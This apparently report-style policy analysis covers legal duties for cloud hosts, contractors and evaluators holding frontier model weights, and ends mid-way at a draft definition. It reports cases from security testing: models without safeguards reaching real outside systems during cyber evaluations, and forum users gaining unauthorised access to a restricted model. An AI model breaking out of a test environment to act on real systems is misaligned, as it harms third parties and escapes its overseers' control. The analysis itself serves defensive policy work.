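# Regulating third parties that hold AI model weights and security-sensitive information

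## Model weights, sensitive information and whom the law binds now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, rent computers from cloud providers, hire contractors, let outside evaluators test unreleased systems and pay security firms to look for vulnerabilities. Any of these outsiders may store or have access to material whose theft could do serious harm. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to require developers to protect some of that material, but they have mostly not settled what obligations the outsiders should have.

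### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

The most valuable of these files contains the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The software that does this arithmetic is fairly short, and much of it is public knowledge. The weights contain most of what months of training produced, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

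A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train but almost nothing to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts and repair faults. These controls depend on the model running on machines the developer manages, so they do not apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. If the thief returns or deletes one copy, nobody can verify that they have not kept another.

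Two early leaks show how model weights get out. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Both models were modest by present standards and neither leak led to a known disaster, so the cases provide little evidence of how much damage to expect from future leaks. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones come out, but its usefulness for tasks such as writing attack software does not fall in the same way.

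Besides model weights, AI developers hold other information worth stealing. An intruder can learn from a security plan which alarms to avoid. Details of access paths, such as who holds administrator rights and which network routes lead to the stored weights, make it faster to find a way in. A rival who knows a developer's training methods may be able to build a comparable model with less computing power and without stealing the weights, and an engineer can pass on much of that knowledge from memory. Unreleased evaluation results may list the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or the dangerous tasks it helps with most. Governments classify some information of this kind about their own systems, but in a private company it is ordinarily unclassified. The term "security-sensitive information" covers it here.

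A third-party holder is anyone, other than the developer, who stores, processes or can access model weights or security-sensitive information. The number of such holders is likely to grow, partly because government policy promotes outside safety audits, and auditors need access to some sensitive material to do their work. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

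How well a holder should protect a copy of a model's weights depends on who might try to steal it. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional attackers who make a modest, opportunistic effort. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 routine operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 top-priority operations by the most capable states. A copy held by a host that meets only SL2 has only SL2 protection, however good the developer's own defences are. The report is partly out of date because its threat model predates AI systems that carry out cyberattacks unprompted, and a given level may already be harder to reach than Nevo and colleagues supposed. None of the statutes and bills below sets a security level.

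### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed text to examine is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most capable models. Its central term, "frontier developer", means an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that only stores, hosts, copies or tests such a model is therefore not a frontier developer.

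Developers then fall into tiers by size, measured together with their affiliates over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms that each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and notify the government of serious incidents, including theft of weights. Only large and very large developers would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks that must cover, among other things, the cybersecurity of their nonpublic weights. A laboratory that had raised billions but had almost no revenue would therefore not have to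 produce a framework, whatever models it had trained.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Amazon rents out computing infrastructure, offers AI models through a service called Bedrock, and develops its own models under the name Nova. If a Nova model passed 10^26 operations and Amazon met the spending test, Amazon would need a framework for that model's weights. The framework has to apply to each frontier model "of such developer", so it would not have to cover a customer's model in the same data centre. The customer would be responsible for its own weights under the bill, if it were large enough. The same guards and engineers may well protect both sets of files, but a regulator could not require Amazon to protect the customer's. A cloud company that trained no frontier model of its own would have no duties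 under the bill.

Some other provisions affect third parties without binding them. A large developer's annual compliance audit must examine how senior staff ensure that employees and contractors carry out the framework. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could presumably use them to make developers demand certain terms from their hosts. Two other provisions leave out third-party access. Deploying a model triggers a public report, but "deploying" does not include giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, which is how many contractors and evaluators get access. A large developer's registration statement must identify the company, its offices, its owners and its contact persons, but need not list where copies of the weights are or who else can access them, so a regulator with complete registrations might still not know which cloud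 companies hold weights.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a contractor that fine-tunes a client's frontier model (trains the finished model further) might become a frontier developer by accident. The text adds the operations used in later fine-tuning to those of the original training run, so on one reading the contractor has "trained" a model above the threshold. The more natural reading is that the count covers only a developer's own successive work on a model, but the wording does not settle the question.

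All of this describes a bill that is still in flux. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. As of 4 December, no hearing or vote on the bill had been reported.

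Trahan has instead been rewriting it. She released a summary of a new version on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the revisions as a weaker override of state law, wider incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of these would put a duty on a third-party holder. Unfinished bills lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, so any version that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

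The override of state law could also affect third parties. Section 9 of the July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI *developers* concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state regulating cloud hosts' custody of weights could argue that hosts are not developers and that custody is not one of the three subjects. Rules for auditors would be harder to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the possibility that courts might read "developer" broadly, which would weaken the argument for hosts too. Trahan's revision would remove most of this concern by letting more protective state laws stand.

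### California, New York and the European Union

Much of the federal drafting follows California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Both use the same 10^26 threshold and the same test of whether a developer has trained, or begun to train, the model. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That wording covers theft by a cloud provider's employees, but the law requires only the developer to describe its safeguards and places no duty on the provider.

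New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version the legislature first passed, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer became the responsible developer. That clause covered outright sales but not hosts or evaluators, which receive a copy of the weights without acquiring those rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that Illinois has since passed a frontier safety bill, which Trahan's office groups with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

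The EU's AI Act uses a different term but has much the same effect. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act presumes "systemic risk" when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test. Providers of such models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. That infrastructure often belongs to a cloud company, but the duty falls only on the provider, which must then obtain the necessary protection from the cloud company by contract.

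The European Commission published an accompanying code of practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers their defences are meant to withstand and to adopting measures to match. Signing is voluntary, and providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The code contains no commitments for cloud companies that are not themselves providers.

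| Rule | Who owes the duty to secure weights | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenues over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Pending in House committee; revision under way |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenues over $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
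| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, on a test close to California's | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |

None of the four rules in the table imposes a duty on a host for holding someone else's weights, though general cybersecurity or export rules may bind it on other grounds.

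The other federal bills of 2026 also focus on the maker or seller of a system. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if a company offers them to others, earned that company at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This focus is sensible because the bills mainly address what a model might do, and the developer decides what to train and when to release it. Safeguarding a model's files is a narrower problem, and the developer is only one of several parties who can fail at it.

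### What "licence" means in this debate

A licence here means government permission to carry on an activity. The government can attach conditions to it and can withdraw it. People in the American debate use the word for several different schemes. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December, would license models. Hashim and colleagues explain that a developer would need approval before releasing one. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed federal charters, patterned on those for national banks, would license companies and forbid a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Her proposal is an outline, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which cloud providers would need a charter.

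The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), the outside assessors that very large developers would have to retain, but not models or developers. To register, a large developer would file a statement, pay a fee and renew every year. The registration section contains no test of fitness. The firm that performs a large developer's annual compliance audit would not need a licence either.

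Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed lighter rules in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. An outline of 30 November, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, would place independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", which would give some outsiders far more sensitive material to protect.

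An "unlicensed third party" is a holder with no direct legal relation to the regulator for the material it holds: no licence, no registration and no duty that the regulator could enforce against it. The term doesn't imply that the firm has failed to get a required permit, since in most cases no permit exists. The status depends on the relationship, so a firm can be unlicensed for some material and not for other material. Amazon, in the example above, would be a registered developer for Nova's weights and an unlicensed third party for its customer's. An IVO assessing a developer would be licensed for that work under the Act, while a security consultant whom the developer had hired privately would be accountable only to the developer, though the consultant might see the same documents.

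## Listing everyone outside the developer who holds protected material

Someone has to identify the third-party holders before anyone can write or judge rules for them. The developer is best placed to list them because it signs the contracts and issues most of the accounts, though a regulator can prescribe what the list must contain. A list of only supplier names would be of little use because it would not distinguish a cloud company that stores an entire model from a consultant who has one confidential memo, and the two could cause very different losses.

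### Four kinds of holding

The developer should determine whether each outside party holds a copy of the weights, can query a model that is unreleased or has fewer safeguards than the public version, administers the systems the weights run on, or has only documents about them.

Losing a copy does the most lasting harm, because nobody can recall it, and each extra copy gives attackers one more place to try.

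Someone with query access can send the model requests and read the answers but never receives the weights. The developer can close the account, so the harm depends mostly on what the user does before that happens. With a model that has fewer safeguards, the user could find flaws in other people's software and write code to exploit them. A user can also save the answers and train another model to imitate them, and closing the account will not undo that.

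An administrator can create accounts, copy disks and switch off logs, even if it never opens the files it looks after. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may therefore be able to copy the weights, tamper with the model or shut it down. One administrator often serves many customers, so a single failure could expose several developers' models.

The harm from a leaked document depends on what it describes. The developer can change its passwords and rearrange its network after a leak, but once a competitor has learned a training method, the developer cannot undo that.

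Many parties hold material in more than one way, so the developer should record a separate answer to each question. "Documents only" then means the other three answers are no.

### The main holders

Cloud companies usually hold copies and administer systems too. According to a brief by the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, they allocate processors for AI developers, store training data and weights, run the services that control who can log in, and collect the activity logs that would reveal an intrusion. If someone steals weights from a cloud, the cloud company may therefore hold much of the evidence. The brief warns that newer clouds specialising in AI may have less mature security than the largest providers, and that developers may accept this because computing power is scarce. Cloud companies also do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without the customer's help, so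 a developer may never learn that its host had a serious weakness.

Some data centre operators provide the building, power and guards but do not run the servers. Their staff can still reach the machines, so these operators belong on the list. A host that stores the weights only in encrypted form also belongs there, and its entry should note who has the keys.

Resellers are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry among the services that will support a new safeguard for its Claude models, but a service's name doesn't show whose machines the model runs on. A reseller that runs the model itself necessarily has the weights on its machines. If it only forwards requests to the developer, it has query access and need not be listed when the model is the ordinary public version.

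Data-labelling contractors write and grade the examples that models learn from. The instructions they receive can show what a developer is trying to teach its next model, and some graders also rate the answers of unreleased models. Evaluation contractors almost always have query access, often with safeguards reduced to measure what the model could do without them. Dario Amodei has proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access", which would also let them see internal documents.

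Penetration testers try, with permission, to break into a company's systems. A successful test may give the tester temporary administrator access, and ends with a written report on how to get in. Incident responders arrive after a real break-in and copy disks and memory as evidence. Those copies may include weights or the keys that decrypt them. The company often hires responders in a hurry, without thinking to update its inventory.

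Auditors and investigators mainly hold documents and what they learn from interviews. This summer, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, to investigate incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. METR gets records of what the models did and may interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it.

Government testers also hold protected material. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. A regulator may have no power over another government's laboratory or an intelligence agency in its own country, but it still needs to know that they have access.

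Customers can also become holders. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners and mentions about 40 other organisations. By June there were about 200 organisations, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The number of people with access was much larger. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, guessed in April that it was in the thousands at the first partner companies alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group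 of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). An inventory that counts only organisations would miss most of these people.

### The Mythos and Mercor incidents

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The report relied on one unnamed person and documents, and the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

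One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly located the model by combining that person's access with information from a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data. The Next Web instead reports that the group knew how Anthropic names its systems, and does not mention Mercor. The Mercor link is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor Mercor appears to have confirmed it.

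The group could use the model, but none of these reports describes a theft of its weights. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. Its members had reportedly avoided offensive hacking tasks, partly to escape notice.

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, but it did not confirm that the access had taken place (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It said it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment or of any harm to its own systems.

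On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, again citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, describes a company-wide security drive that cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. The drive began in early April and the post does not mention the forum group, so it is unclear whether the incident prompted any of the changes. A developer can withdraw query access at any time, but only from users it knows about. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group used one of the world's most closely restricted models for two weeks before the public heard of it.

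Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, suffered a breach in late March. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. A criminal group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* noted that Mercor had not confirmed the claim.

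Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported concern that the stolen files might have revealed how leading developers train their models, as well as personal data. Mercor later said that an internal investigation had found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor has an obvious interest in playing down the breach, as Lapsus$ had in exaggerating it.

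If the reported link between the two incidents is real, information about Anthropic's practices held by one supplier made a person's access at another supplier more dangerous, so documents on the list can also cause harm. LiteLLM would probably not have been on any developer's list of holders, because it was a supplier to Mercor, and a company can install a free library without signing anything or telling its customers.

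### Other supplier failures

A vendor can also fail without any outside attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run in an environment belonging to Irregular, an evaluation company. The models, which lacked the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public versions, had to break into fictional targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models got into the real systems of three organisations.

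The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched old records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. No weights were at risk, since the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. An inventory would have correctly listed Irregular as a company with query access to less-guarded models, but the failure could still have happened. To help prevent it, the entry would also have needed to include whether the test environment could reach the internet and which company was responsible for checking.

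Data from other industries suggest that breaches involving third parties are common. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of the breaches in the company's 2026 annual study involved a third party. The share was about 15% in the 2024 edition and 30% in the 2025 edition. The 2026 study covered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026).

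These figures do not measure the chance that any particular supplier will fail. In recent editions, Verizon has defined third-party involvement broadly enough to include attacks through flaws in a vendor's software, so many of the cases would not involve a careless contractor. The data are from 2025 and do not cover AI developers separately.

### Compiling the list

Before turning to its contracts, the developer should list every model version worth protecting, including intermediate copies saved during training and any version with reduced safeguards. For each version, it should use storage records, backup schedules and server logs to find where copies are and whose equipment or staff can reach them. It should then list every account on those systems held by a non-employee, and every outside account that can query a restricted model.

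The next step is to check the list against contracts and payment records. If the developer is paying a company that is not on the list, someone should ask what files that company has received by email. An account that matches no current contract is more worrying than a paid company missing from the list.

Each entry needs the four answers, the model versions concerned, the location, the number of people with access, the purpose and an end date. It should also name an employee responsible for the relationship, any of the holder's suppliers that can reach the material, and the holder's owners. Ownership can matter at short notice. The White House told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos, because of alleged ties to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which relayed reporting by WIRED. SK Telecom denied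 the ties.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, uses two cloud providers and six vendors. Its legal department drafts an inventory from current contracts, and its engineers then check the draft against the systems.

| Outside party | Its work | Draft from contracts | After checking the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Trains and stores models | Copy; administers | Copy; administers. An abandoned model is still in a second data centre |
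| Cloud B | Runs the released model for its own customers | Copy; administers | No change |
| Labelling firm | Writes and grades training examples | Documents only | Documents; can query an unreleased model. A staffing agency's workers can too |
| Evaluation firm | Tests unreleased models for hacking ability | Can query; documents | Can query; documents. Four accounts belong to people who have left |
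| Penetration tester | Tested the network in March | Documents only | Documents; administers, because its test account still works |
| Incident responder | Investigated a break-in last year | Not listed: contract over | Copy, inside disk images kept as evidence; documents |
| Sign-in supplier | Runs the staff login service | Not listed: treated as office software | Administers, because it can create accounts |
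| Auditor | Checks compliance each year | Documents only | No change |

The lawyers' draft lists two parties with copies of the weights, but the engineers find three. They also find four administrators instead of two, and only one of the three parties listed as holding just documents belongs in that group. Larkfield should close the penetration tester's account the same day, since that takes minutes and removes a route to every model on the network. It should ask the incident responder to destroy the disk images, or to return them if a court may need them, though Larkfield cannot prove that no other copy exists. Dealing with the staffing agency will take longer, because Larkfield has no contract with it and must work through the labelling firm.

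### How an inventory goes wrong

Larkfield's errors are common. Copies accumulate because engineers have good reasons to make them, such as backing up files before a risky change, keeping a second set nearer to customers, or giving a colleague a snapshot to test. Deleting the original doesn't delete these copies. Automatic backups are especially easy to forget because no one decides to make each one.

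Subcontracting hides people in a different way. The labelling firm knows about its staffing agency, and the agency knows its workers and the software they use, but Larkfield deals only with the labelling firm. Each company can answer honestly about its direct suppliers without anyone seeing the whole chain. Larkfield can ask each supplier to put the same questions to its own suppliers, but the answers are likely to become less reliable with every step. It is more dependable to limit what passes down the chain, for instance by making the agency's workers use accounts that Larkfield issues.

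Accounts stay open after a project ends because one department usually ends the project and another closes the accounts. The developer also may not hear when someone leaves a contractor. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends removing inactive accounts as one defence against breaches through vendors. That would miss an account that a former employee still uses or an intruder has taken over. Putting an expiry date on every outside account deals with both, though it causes some irritation when a contractor loses access in the middle of a job.

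The list can also omit a fact that nobody expected to need. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Outlook Business reported that Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply and could not identify the affected users in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Most of those users were ordinary customers, who would not appear in an inventory of holders. A developer could face the same problem with its contractors' staff if it had recorded their employers but not their nationalities.

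### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The US government has asked frontier developers for part of this information before. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models, provisionally those trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the companies had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and what measures protected them. They also had to report on the security of training and the results of safety tests.

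The question about possession would have covered Larkfield's two cloud providers, but not the sign-in supplier or the evaluation firm. It would also have covered the incident responder, if anyone had remembered the disk images. The developer had to answer the question, so the government's information could be no better than the developer's own records.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Critics argued that the Act concerned production, not restriction. LawAI thought that argument was weak but noted that past governments had mostly used the power for one-off industry surveys, while the order required ongoing reports. An inventory of holders also needs ongoing reporting, because it goes out of date whenever a contract ends or an engineer makes a backup.

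The Commerce Department began requiring some reports by late January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

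## Defining the information to be protected

Larkfield's inventory listed everything that outsiders held, including old emails and disk images. A law that protected all of it would be unworkable, so whoever writes the rule must specify which items it covers. They can list protected items in advance, such as the weights of any model trained above a certain threshold and the security plans for the systems that store those weights. Or they can write a test, such as "any information whose disclosure would help someone steal a model", for people to apply case by case.

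A closed list gives clear notice, because an engineer at a cloud company can check whether a customer's file is on it without guessing what a thief might do with the file. But lists go out of date, and legislators can make them hard to update. The current U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover them. The Act also defines "model weight" but no wider class of sensitive information, so a network plan showing how to reach the weights would not be protected in its own right.

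An open test adapts better, but someone has to apply it, often a contractor with little time and no view of the whole system. US export rules on military technology define "technical data" by what the information is useful for, whoever or whatever produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that deciding whether one piece of information qualifies typically takes hours of expert work. Catch-all phrases are even harder to apply. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 includes theft of "model weights, parameters, or other nonpublic model information" in a list of risks. The vagueness does little harm there, but a rule with penalties that used this phrase as its definition would also cover trivial details, such as the training team's schedule.

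### Sections 147 and 148 of the Atomic Energy Act

US nuclear law uses both a list and a test to define protected information. Congress added section 147, headed "Safeguards information" in the U.S. Code, to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of information that "specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed" security measures or procedures for keeping track of nuclear material. Security measures include plans, procedures and equipment. The section also covers the location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety.

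To be protected, information must be on the list, and its disclosure must be reasonably likely to have "a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on national security, "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". A plant's catering contract fails the first condition. A ten-year-old guard roster might meet the first but fail the second.

The Commission must make the finding of harm when it issues a regulation or order, so a contractor can mostly check a document against a list of protected types. The harm test therefore limits the regulator more than it burdens the holder. The Commission must also apply only "the minimum restrictions needed" and report to Congress what it intends to protect, why disclosure would be harmful, and which alternatives it considered. Courts can review its decisions under the procedure for freedom-of-information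 cases, in which the agency bears the burden of proof.

The routes and quantities of shipments of nuclear waste and spent fuel could be useful to a saboteur, but also to the towns along the way. Congress settled this conflict itself by barring the Commission from using the Act to stop anyone publishing this information.

Section 148, which Congress added in 1981, covers unclassified information about nuclear defence work. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* lets the Secretary of Energy restrict information "pertaining to" the design of nuclear facilities, their physical security, or declassified weapons information. "Pertaining to" is much looser than "specifically identifies", and the section was not limited to defence programmes until Congress amended it in January 1983. Universities and librarians still protested against the Energy Department's first draft regulations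 later that year, and the department narrowed them before finishing in 1985.

Section 148 has a harm test and a minimum-restrictions clause like those in section 147. It usefully adds that the Secretary may consider how likely a theft or an illegal weapon would be if the information had never been available. This lets officials judge how much difference secrecy would make, which is very little if a thief could learn the same thing from a textbook.

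Both sections once required quarterly reports on how officials used these powers. The requirement lapsed for section 147 in 2000, and Congress repealed it for section 148 in 2013. An AI statute that relied on reporting to prevent overuse could lose that protection in the same way.

### Classification 4E091

The US government has written a legal definition of protected weights once, in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule. It created export classification 4E091, which covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained using 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters meant any values learned in training. Exporting them would have required a licence, with exceptions for some recipients.

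The bureau chose computing power as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models, including some from foreign suppliers, were already in use around the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection. According to the notes to 4E091, the count for a simple model is about 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. Each weight takes part in two operations when the model processes a piece of data and four more when training corrects the model. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for each word fragment would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion fragments.

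The bureau exempted published weights. It also exempted models built on them, unless the extra training exceeded a quarter of a set amount and was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Closed models weaker than the best published model were exempt too, because people would have no reason to steal a model worse than one they could download.

The classification never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule was still on the books in mid-2026, though the bureau was not enforcing it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). A new rule on access to advanced chips, effective 19 November 2026, removed it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule also removed 4E091. The classification's wording is still the most careful available, but nobody has tested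 it in practice.

### Fifty years of "sensitive but unclassified"

Governments have long wanted a category between secret and public, and American experience with one is mostly discouraging.

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning military technology from American universities. They used export rules to keep foreign scientists out of some meetings, and in 1982 the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. University presidents protested. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open research. The panel accepted controls in a few grey areas, provided, among other conditions, that the technology had a clear military use and was not available from another source.

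President Reagan adopted most of this approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined "fundamental research" as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The government was to classify such research if it needed protection, and otherwise place no restrictions on federally funded work except those in statutes. No later administration has rescinded the directive. It would protect a university team studying published models, but most training research at frontier developers falls outside its definition because the companies keep it proprietary.

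Outside universities, the middle category kept growing. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy on "sensitive but unclassified" information broad enough to cover economic and agricultural data. Congress objected, and his successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House urged agencies to protect more of their information, and agencies invented labels such as "Law Enforcement Sensitive". In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 56 different designations across 26 agencies. Most of the agencies had no policy on which employees could apply a label and did not check whether employees used the labels properly. More than half reported trouble sharing such information.

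President Obama replaced the labels with Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) by an executive order in November 2010. An agency can use the CUI label only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting the information, and officials may not use it under the order if they have significant doubt about whether the information qualifies. The National Archives keeps a public register of the categories. The detailed regulation followed only in 2016. In 2023, the Defense Department's inspector general found that staff were still leaving required markings off documents and missing training.

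These reviews are good evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of over-marking, because none of them measured how many documents in a random sample had needed a label. There are individual cases of over-marking. In 2014, for example, staff of the House oversight committee found that the Transportation Security Administration had labelled some information sensitive to avoid releasing it, and had released other information against the advice of its own specialists. Employees also have an incentive to over-mark, since they can get into trouble for leaving a label off but rarely do for adding one.

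CUI covers only information that the government owns or that someone creates or holds for it, so it would not cover a developer's weights on a commercial cloud unless they were part of government work. Congress could borrow CUI's design, especially the public register and the rule about doubt, but it would have to provide the legal authority separately.

### A draft definition

Someone drafting a rule for third-party holders could take the structure of section 147 and the counting method of 4E091. The result might look like this:

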